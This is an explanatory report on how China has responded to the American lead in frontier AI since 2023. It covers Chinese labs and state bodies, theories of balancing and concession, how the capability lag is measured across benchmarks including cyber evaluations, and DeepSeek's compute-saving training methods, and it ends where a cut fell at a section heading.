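# China's response to the American lead in frontier AI since 2023

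## Background: the American lead, China's AI developers, and three possible responses

Since early 2023, American companies have made the world's most capable AI models. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index of capability, finds that every model to lead its index since then was American, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. China is the closest competitor. Its developers release strong models at short intervals and often let anyone download them, while its government promotes AI across the wider economy, monitors what leaves the country, courts other states and talks to the US government. Observers disagree about whether China has accepted second place, wants to limit American power, or intends to take the lead.

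### Frontier models, compute and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a model can lose that status without changing. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the tests of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because four American companies had released newer models, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026). Much of the confusion about whether China "has" frontier AI arises because people define the term more or less broadly. Kimi K3 was a frontier model in July if the term covers the top handful of models, but it never was if the term covers only the single best.

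Compute is the processing capacity available to train, test and run models. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts its training data well. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It puts Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶, a figure it labels speculative, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, at about 4.2 × 10²⁴.

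The Chinese model therefore used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. Yet it scored 145 on the index, far above GPT-4's 126 and only slightly below Grok 4's 147. Training methods improve, so a given amount of compute goes further each year, and a shortage of compute does not translate directly into a shortage of capability. A shortage still holds developers back, because they also need compute to try out ideas before a big training run and to serve customers after it. Chinese developers face such a shortage because American-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

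A developer publishes a model's weights by putting the trained parameters online for download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and adapt the model, and the developer can no longer withdraw it or see how people use it. The training data and code may stay private, so "open-weight" is a more exact term than "open-source". A developer that keeps its weights private can sell access instead, with customers sending requests to its servers and getting answers back.

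Companies release both open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI lists the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 as having unrestricted open weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as having open weights with some limits on use. Alibaba offered its large Qwen3-Max only through its servers, two months after publishing the weights of a smaller model from the same series. The American company OpenAI also published an open-weight model in August 2025. In general, though, the leading American companies keep their best models closed, and China supplies many of the available open-weight models.

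### The companies

Six Chinese developers matter most for what follows.

DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Few people abroad had heard of it before January 2025, when its R1 model showed that a cheaper Chinese system could challenge American ones, and share prices fell around the world. DeepSeek previewed a successor, V4, in April 2026.

Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen models. It has released them in many sizes, and in July 2026 it previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which it called the most powerful in the series.

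Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Kimi K3 caught Silicon Valley by surprise in the summer of 2026.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, spun out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It released version 5.2 of its GLM models in June 2026 and version 5.3 in August.

ByteDance owns TikTok and runs Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot. Its video generator Seedance is among the most capable of its kind.

MiniMax, a startup in Shanghai, makes language, speech and video models and sells consumer apps that run on them.

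Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, a commentary in *Fortune*, argues that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. Gul calls DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai minor players beside companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Gul's examples include Meituan, a food-delivery company whose first entry in the race reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within weeks of its release in June 2026. OpenRouter ranks models by use, however, and a cheap model can be popular without being near the frontier. There is good evidence that China has many competitive developers, but weaker evidence that each of them could take the lead.

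### The state

"Beijing" is shorthand for several bodies, all directed by the Communist Party. The State Council, the cabinet headed by the premier, issues national programmes such as AI Plus, the plan to use AI in industry, science, consumption, public services and administration. The National Development and Reform Commission turns such programmes into plans and steers public investment. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, and a company must pass its security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, so it has a large say in which technologies may leave the country. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents China's AI proposals abroad and takes part in talks with the United States.

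These bodies want different things from AI. ABC News reports that top leaders have called for faster development and technological self-reliance, but also for control of the risks. A planner who wants AI in every factory and a security minister who fears what it may do can therefore both be following national policy. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in an article that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political and ideological security. He named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as systems that make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

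The companies are businesses that need customers, investors and engineers, and they compete for them as hard with one another as with American rivals. Those with foreign markets also respond to legal threats abroad. ByteDance, for example, paused the worldwide release of Seedance in 2026 because Hollywood studios had threatened to sue. The state can license, subsidise, summon or stop these firms, and they know it. But it does not set their release schedules, and not every new model is a move by the Chinese government.

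### Timeline, 2023–2026

Epoch AI dates the model releases up to 2025 in this table, and ABC News those of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| August 2023 | China's interim rules for public generative AI services take effect |
| October 2023 | President Xi Jinping announces China's Global AI Governance Initiative |
| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva |
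| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights |
| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang proposes a world organisation for cooperation on AI |
| August 2025 | The State Council issues the AI Plus programme |
| November 2025 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2 Thinking |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek previews V4 |
| June 2026 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranks third in the world |
| July 2026 | The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) begins life in Shanghai |
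| September 2026 | Xi prepares to visit Washington to meet President Donald Trump |

At the end of November 2026 Gul still described the frontier as a contest among three American companies.

### Concession, balancing and a bid to overtake

Scholars of international relations have debated for decades how states respond to a stronger one. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that because no authority stands above states, each must see to its own survival. States therefore care first about keeping their position and tend to side with the weaker coalition against the stronger, which is called balancing. Joining the stronger side is called bandwagoning. Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) argues that states balance against threats rather than power alone, and that the level of threat depends on a state's power, geographic proximity, offensive capabilities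 and perceived intentions. Walt finds that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning.

These terms originally described armies and alliances. Applying them to AI models, most of which private firms build and sell, works only if each term comes with some account of what one would expect to see if it applied.

Concession here means accepting the leader's position and adjusting to it, for instance by giving up the contest for first place or by seeking terms. It comes close to Walt's later definition of bandwagoning, quoted in Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), in which the vulnerable state makes "asymmetrical concessions to the dominant power" and accepts a subordinate role. Schweller objects that the ordinary word for this is capitulation. People join a bandwagon because they expect to gain by it, and so do states. Stalin, for example, joined the war against Japan in 1945 more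 for the spoils than for safety. The objection is relevant to AI because a country might settle for second place without feeling beaten. A fast follower, a developer that reproduces a leader's advance soon after it appears, avoids much of the cost and risk of making the advance first, and a government could decide that it is content with that position.

If China had conceded the American lead, its developers would no longer measure new models against the best American ones and would focus on applications instead. The government would fund the use of AI and spend little on large training runs. It would abandon self-reliance wherever a foreign product worked better. In diplomacy, it would accept limits on Chinese AI that did not bind American companies, or agree to rules Washington had drafted, and get little in return. Since equals also negotiate, talks would be evidence of concession only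 if China gave up more than the United States did.

Balancing means acting to offset a stronger state's power. *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2005) summarises the theory that states check a dangerous concentration of power either by building up their own capabilities (internal balancing) or by pooling them with those of allies (external balancing). If China were balancing internally, one would expect its models to keep the American lead tolerable, with no great effort to abolish it. The state would keep paying for domestic models, talent and compute even where buying from abroad was cheaper, spread AI through the economy as a source of national strength, and hold back technologies that might help its rival. If China were balancing externally, it would gather partners, for example by offering other governments Chinese models so that they depend less on American ones.

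States can balance externally without forming a military alliance. In *Soft Balancing against the United States*, written after the invasion of Iraq, Pape (2005) argues that major powers had begun to use international institutions, economic statecraft and diplomatic arrangements to delay, frustrate and undermine American policies without directly challenging American military strength. An international AI organisation based in Shanghai is an obvious candidate for the label "soft balancing".

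But the soft-balancing label is easy to apply, which is why Brooks and Wohlforth wrote their reply to the thesis. A state may hamper American policy because it wants economic gains, has security worries in its own region, sincerely disagrees with a particular policy, or finds that defiance plays well at home. None of these motives has anything to do with checking American power. Brooks and Wohlforth propose two tests. The first is whether the policy promises to shift power or impose real constraints, or is only symbolic. The second is what the government will give up for it. They put little weight on speeches, because a government gives up little by talking about a multipolar world.

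Brooks and Wohlforth found that the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which China founded with Russia and Central Asian states, dealt mainly with borders and terrorism, though some observers saw it as a counterweight to the United States. They also found that its members put few resources into its counterterrorism centre, and that China and Russia sided with Washington in the war on terror after September 2001. WAICO may turn out differently, but to count as balancing it would need a budget, commitments that bind its members, and some willingness in Beijing to accept worse relations with Washington for its sake.

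A bid to overtake means committing resources to becoming the leader, not just to keeping the gap tolerable. The idea draws on Schweller's criticism that Waltz and Walt assume the perspective of a satisfied state, which will sacrifice a lot to protect what it has but little to improve its rank. Some states are revisionist, meaning that they want values they do not yet possess and will take risks to get them. Power transition theory, as described in a University of Hawaii summary of a 2000 book by Ronald Tammen and colleagues, has a related concept of a dissatisfied challenger that approaches parity with the dominant state. The theory is about when wars break out, but only its concept of the challenger is relevant here.

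A Chinese attempt to overtake the United States should show first in spending on training runs at least as large as the leader's, at a cost that near-term sales could not justify. Developers would try to reach new capabilities first rather than wait to see what works for others. The state might pool scarce compute and talent in a few laboratories and name AGI, an AI that can do most human intellectual work, as a goal in its plans. Abroad, Beijing would resist any agreement that locked in the current ranking, though it might welcome one that slowed only the leader. Developers would probably also stop publishing the weights of their best models as they approached the frontier, since a leader gives away more by publishing than a follower does. This last sign is less reliable than the others, because a company may close its models simply to earn money from them.

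Seeking a tolerable gap is hard to distinguish from internal balancing, in which a country seeks first place, because a country well behind the leader would try to catch up in either case. Better models every few months are consistent with both goals. The scale of the spending and how the state uses an advance are better evidence. A clear test would be whether the effort slackens when the gap becomes small, but that requires the gap to become small and stay small.

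The three readings are not the only possible explanations. Economic interest, the first of Brooks and Wohlforth's rival explanations, could account for much of what Chinese companies do, and a government might promote AI for growth even if there were no American lead. A new Kimi or Qwen model is primarily evidence about Moonshot's or Alibaba's business. It is also evidence about China's strategy if officials ordered it, funded it, or allowed it despite drawbacks they could see.

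## How far behind Chinese models are, and how that is measured

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models from six weeks to eight months behind the best American ones. Some of these figures describe the same model in the same week. Most of the disagreement comes from which tasks are tested and how the results are converted into a length of time.

### From many tests to one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Simply averaging a model's percentages across benchmarks is a poor way to sum up its ability, because a weak model tested only on easy benchmarks would score higher than a strong one tested on hard ones. Researchers have therefore borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time.

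The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, uses the simplest version. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model succeeds half the time. Both values are latent, meaning nobody can observe them directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the whole table of passes and failures. Nobody has to decide in advance which tasks are hard, because the search assigns high difficulty to tasks that strong models fail and high ability to models that solve them.

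Epoch AI's index treats each whole benchmark as one exam question with a difficulty and a slope. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), defines difficulty as the ability at which a model would score 50%, and slope as how sharply scores change with ability. In the formula, the slope multiplies the difference between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty (θ − δ). A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but almost all much stronger models score near 100% on it and almost all much weaker ones score near zero. Because the method estimates difficulty and slope for each benchmark, it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

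The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so only differences within one scale mean anything. Epoch AI's score of 150 for GPT-5 can't be compared with CAISI's 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that 400 points on CAISI's scale multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model with a 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, which is a chance of 10/11, or about 91%. Another 400 points bring the odds to 100 to 1, or about 99%.

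The first 400 points in this example added 41 percentage points to the score, and the next 400 added only eight. Equal gains in ability therefore look smaller as models approach a perfect score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on CAISI's scale, 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as good. GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

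### From a score to months

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. To find it, one looks for the date when an American model first matched the Chinese model's score. Usually no American model matches it exactly, because scores jump from one release to the next. One can count from the release of the American model that scored just below it, which gives a longer lag, or just above it, which gives a shorter one. One can also draw a trend line of scores over time through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines.

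The blogger scaling01 did all of these for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026. He or she estimated that it would score 155.5 on Epoch AI's scale, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex of 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro of 5 March. The lag was 5.3 months behind the first model or 4.4 behind the second, while the trend lines gave 6.1. Trend lines are less sensitive to release dates, but they smooth out real leaps. If Kimi K3 was a leap, a line that passes through its weaker predecessors makes China look further behind than it was.

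The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. On scaling01's trend line, Chinese models would reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 161, around 7 March 2027. That is eleven months after Anthropic announced the model and nearly eight after Kimi K3 appeared. The 90% band around the line runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The forward-looking gap equals the backward-looking one when both sides improve at the same steady pace, and is longer when the follower improves more slowly. News reports nearly always give the backward-looking gap, so a headline of "six months behind" does not mean that China will have today's best American capabilities in six months.

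A gap in points does not convert to a fixed number of months either. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, since January 2026. Yet OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about eight points, between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, at 151.6 with an interval of 148 to 159, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's interval of 155 to 166.

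### Estimates up to the summer of 2026

The most widely quoted estimate of the lag, Epoch AI's seven months, is an average over models released between 2023 and December 2025. The gaps Epoch AI found ranged from four to 14 months. The average summarizes the three years fairly, but it is a poor guide to any particular month because one good release can shorten the lag considerably.

In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested about two, because they put the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, from the previous August. The difference between two months and eight comes largely from the choice of tests:

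| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
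| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

The Chinese model scored close to the American ones in science and mathematics, where it sometimes beat Opus 4.6. It scored much lower than they did on the first three tests, and DeepSeek had not reported results for any of those. PortBench is CAISI's own test and is not public, and only a few outside parties have access to the puzzle set.

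An outsider therefore cannot check whether PortBench's tasks or marking favour American models, and CAISI works for one of the two governments concerned. The estimated lag also depends on how the results are weighted. CAISI weights its five fields equally, although it tested two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, with only one benchmark each. Those were two of the model's three weakest results. Giving most of the weight to science and mathematics would produce a much shorter lag from the same table.

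But private tasks are much less likely to be in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly. The ARC Prize Foundation, not the US government, made the abstract puzzles. The eight-month estimate depends on CAISI's weighting, but there is little reason to think CAISI invented the weakness.

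Britain's AISI looked only at hacking and found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI findings quoted in July 2026 in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The lag was longer when a model had to link many skills together. On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, but on a long simulated attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

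Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence found an average gap of 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026. Its figure fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October China Daily reported a new Bloomberg figure of about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

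These percentages are hard to interpret. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic stood at 1,503 in March and Alibaba at 1,449, a difference of 3.6%. But Arena ratings resemble chess ratings, whose zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from both would widen the gap to nearly 11% without any change in the models. If the ratings follow the usual chess formula, a 54-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model about 58 times in 100. That is a small lead, but it is weak evidence of how the models compare on tasks that most voters would never set.

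Another problem with percentages of correct answers is that they bunch together near the top. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, so the Chinese model made two and a half times as many mistakes, although the gap was only six percentage points. A shrinking gap may mean that Chinese models are catching up, or only that both countries' models have few wrong answers left to correct. Bloomberg's series probably reflects both, since Chinese models did improve quickly over those months.

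### Kimi K3

Careful measurements of the same model can differ widely, as Kimi K3's results show. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The day after its release, it scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), ranking third behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only three points separated the three models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked first in a test of automated office software and second in a private test of long knowledge-work assignments.

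Arena users also ranked the Kimi model above every American model for building web pages and level with GPT-5.6 Sol for general text, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

The hacking tests by Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI came a week later. In ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and has to turn it into a working attack, one stage at a time. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable models reached it in an average of 20 out of 41 attempts.

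The testers also had the models attempt a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times.

Kimi K3 placed third in the world in one ranking and far behind in another, partly because the two tested different things. scaling01 calculates that short programming problems and agent tasks, in which an AI system carries out several steps on its own, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks contained no hacking tests and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

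Longer tasks can also widen the gap between models. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 32 steps of the network attack were equally hard and independent. A model that completes each step 98.7% of the time would then finish about 65% of its attempts, while one that completes each step 93% of the time would finish about 10%. On a benchmark of single steps, the two models would score less than six percentage points apart.

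Clark suspected "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model to popular tests in a way that harms its performance elsewhere. Rankings that use private tests are a partial check on this, and their evidence was mixed, since Kimi K3 did very well on the private knowledge-work test. It did poorly on ExploitBench, but that test is public, so secrecy does not explain the result. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot worked hardest on programming and office tasks, which customers pay for, and that this did not automatically make the model good at hacking.

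The hacking results also have limits. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have used all of it. Kimi K3's overall hacking score came only from ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. The simulated network had no defenders. Still, the gap at the final stage of ExploitBench is too large to be due to chance.

The estimated lag in months varies severalfold with the choice of index. The blogger scaling01 found Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and roughly five months behind on Epoch AI's scale. Scaling01 prefers the longer figure because Epoch AI's method accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark and does not rely on hand-picked weights. That is a good reason to prefer it as a measure of general ability, but the shorter figure may be more useful to a company choosing a programming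 assistant.

### American models that few people can use

All these counts use release dates, but companies have their models before they release them. Some version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, was available to employees from 24 February 2026, according to company documentation cited by scaling01. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. The public got a model of about the same strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. When a Chinese model reaches that level, its measured lag will vary by up to three and a half months depending on which of these three dates is used.

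Whether to count models that are not on public sale made no difference to Kimi K3's backward-looking gap. It scored below Mythos Preview, so its closest American equivalents were older models that anyone could buy. But the choice does affect rankings, because leaving out the leader's best system moves the models below it up. A model that ranks third among those on public sale may rank lower when all models are counted.

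Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so only the difference between the two countries' release delays should be added to the lag. scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly, which might add about a month. That is a guess, and the real figure could change with every release.

The blogger also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had finished stronger models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and were holding them back. The blogger argued that nobody would have talked about China catching up if these models had been public. Both were on sale by late October.

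### Is the gap widening again?

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced much of its index, so that tests with private tasks or answers made up 60% of it and scientific work done by agents got more weight (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The firm had already added private tests in September to prevent companies from gaming the results (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had ranked fourth in the old version with 55 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It scored 46 in the new version.

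By early December it was twelfth, and there was no Chinese model in the top ten. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), gives the latest scores:

| Date | Version of the index | Leading model | Best Kimi model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 4 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| October 2026 | 4.3 | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 27 October 2026 | 5 | 58 | 46 | 12 |
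| Early December 2026 | 5.0.2 | 65 | 47 | 18 |

The gap grew by 15 points between July and December, but a change in the tests added nine of those points overnight. New American models, especially Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, added the other six. Only those six points are evidence that the United States pulled further ahead during the autumn.

The nine points may instead show that the gap had been larger all along. Qi thinks so, and argues that difficult programming and long independent work measure a model better than the questions in older tests. The detailed results partly fit this view. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on the new scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for the best American model, and 37% compared with 68% on a set of very hard exam questions. But it came first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two programming tests, with 67%. An index that gave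 more weight to that test and less to science would show a much smaller gap.

Public tests distort the gaps between models more than their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for AI services that adjusts for quality, as measured by benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1. But it changed the estimated price trend, a fall of 0.73 log points a year, by 0.49, because the gaps between models' scores changed even though their order barely did. A lag in months depends on those same gaps, so one can be fairly confident that American models lead but much less confident about whether the lead is three months or seven.

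Some Chinese experts saw a much smaller gap that autumn. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that it had shrunk to two or three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy for information technology, said Chinese models were broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Yu's distinction matches the test results better than any single number does. The article came out before the new index and the latest American releases.

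Apart from the leaderboard, there are other reasons to expect the gap to keep growing. American companies now try harder to stop distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, and Chinese companies are short of compute for the later stages of training. Qi is more concerned that the best models are now used to help build their successors. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mainly because the company uses AI in its own research. If a leading company speeds up in this way, its lead could grow even if its rivals don't slow down.

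If METR is right, measuring the lag in months also becomes misleading. At 1.9 times the old speed, models improve as much in seven months as they used to in 13. Chinese models could stay seven months behind while the gap in capability nearly doubled.

Qi himself says there is not yet enough evidence that such a lasting difference in speed exists. Trend lines do not settle the question either. In July scaling01 extended the trends on two measures. On Epoch AI's scale, Chinese models were projected never to catch up, while on the Artificial Analysis index they were projected to take the lead in late 2027. In a late November analysis for the technology site Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months. A nine-month lag would be longer than Epoch AI's average but well within the range since 2023.

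The timing of releases makes the recent change look sharper than it was. A follower's gap is smallest when it launches a model and grows until its next launch. Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K3 a day after its launch, while the December scores compare a Chinese model from October with American models only weeks old. Moonshot's next major release will be a better test of whether the gap has widened, if Artificial Analysis has not changed the index again by then.

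## How Chinese developers follow the frontier with less compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But Chinese models stayed within months of the American ones, partly because following costs less than leading and partly because Chinese engineers have found many ways to save compute. American companies and officials say Chinese developers also train on the answers of American models.

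### Why following is cheaper than leading

A company at the frontier has to fund experiments that fail as well as those that succeed. Suppose it tests ten ideas at equal cost and one works. A rival that finds out which one worked can run one test instead of ten. The rival also knows the goal is reachable, so it takes less risk when it commits people and chips to it.

Followers pick up this knowledge from published papers, engineers who change employers, and the leader's product. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before it answers, several laboratories built their own versions within months, some with several times less training compute.

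Copying still takes time and money. A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leading developer would keep improving in the meantime. Public information also leaves a lot out. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't skip most of the approaches that fail.

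The tenfold gap in spending is between Anthropic and two startups. It is a poor guide to Alibaba or ByteDance, which have much larger businesses behind them. Epoch AI lacks the data to compare the total compute budgets of China and the United States. Its best guess in April 2026 was that the overall gap had changed little in recent years, though the gap in compute for the largest training runs had grown somewhat.

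*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) calls the compute shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Graylin spoke to Chinese developers at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and found that they still trained their frontier models largely on recent Nvidia-class chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. Because of the shortage, their engineers also had to spend time adapting each model to Chinese chips.

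### Mixture of experts

DeepSeek described its V3 model of December 2024 and its R1 model of January 2025 in unusual detail. Newer models have long since overtaken them, but V3 and R1 remain the best worked examples of how to save compute.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary "dense" model uses all of its parameters to process each token. By a common rule of thumb, training one takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

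V3 has 256 such experts in a typical layer, and for each token a small component called the router picks the eight it scores highest, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains. The layer then adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores. One further expert processes every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and uses 37 billion of them, or about one in 18, for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

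V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb therefore gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That comparison somewhat overstates V3's savings, because a dense model of that size would probably also have been more capable. The method reduces computation but not memory use, since all 671 billion parameters must be loaded in case the router picks them.

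Routers also tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the rest idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

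Google researchers had published large models of this kind years before DeepSeek did, and the French company Mistral released one in late 2023 that used 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token, or 28%. DeepSeek reduced that share to 5.5%.

### Cheaper attention

To predict the next token, a model calculates which earlier tokens matter most, a step called attention. The software stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer so it doesn't have to recompute them. This cache grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory, limiting how many customers the chip can serve at once.

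DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores one much shorter list per token, plus a few numbers that record the token's position, and computes the keys and values from that list. This takes a little extra arithmetic but saves a lot of memory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a saving of up to 93.3%, which would shrink a 100-gigabyte cache to about seven gigabytes.

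### Low-precision training

Developers had usually trained large models with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. DeepSeek's engineers used eight-bit numbers for most of V3's multiplications, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16-bit ones. But eight bits can represent only 256 different values. If a few very large numbers share a scale with many small ones, the small ones all get rounded to nearly the same value.

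The engineers therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only in its own group. They also found that Nvidia's chips added up eight-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so their software moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip at short intervals. Attention, the router and a few other sensitive parts kept their higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

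Export controls influenced the design as well. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. V3's experts are spread across different machines, so data has to travel between machines, which could have taken about as long as the calculations. The engineers arranged the work so that the chips could calculate and communicate at the same time, and limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

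### Learning from answers that a program can check

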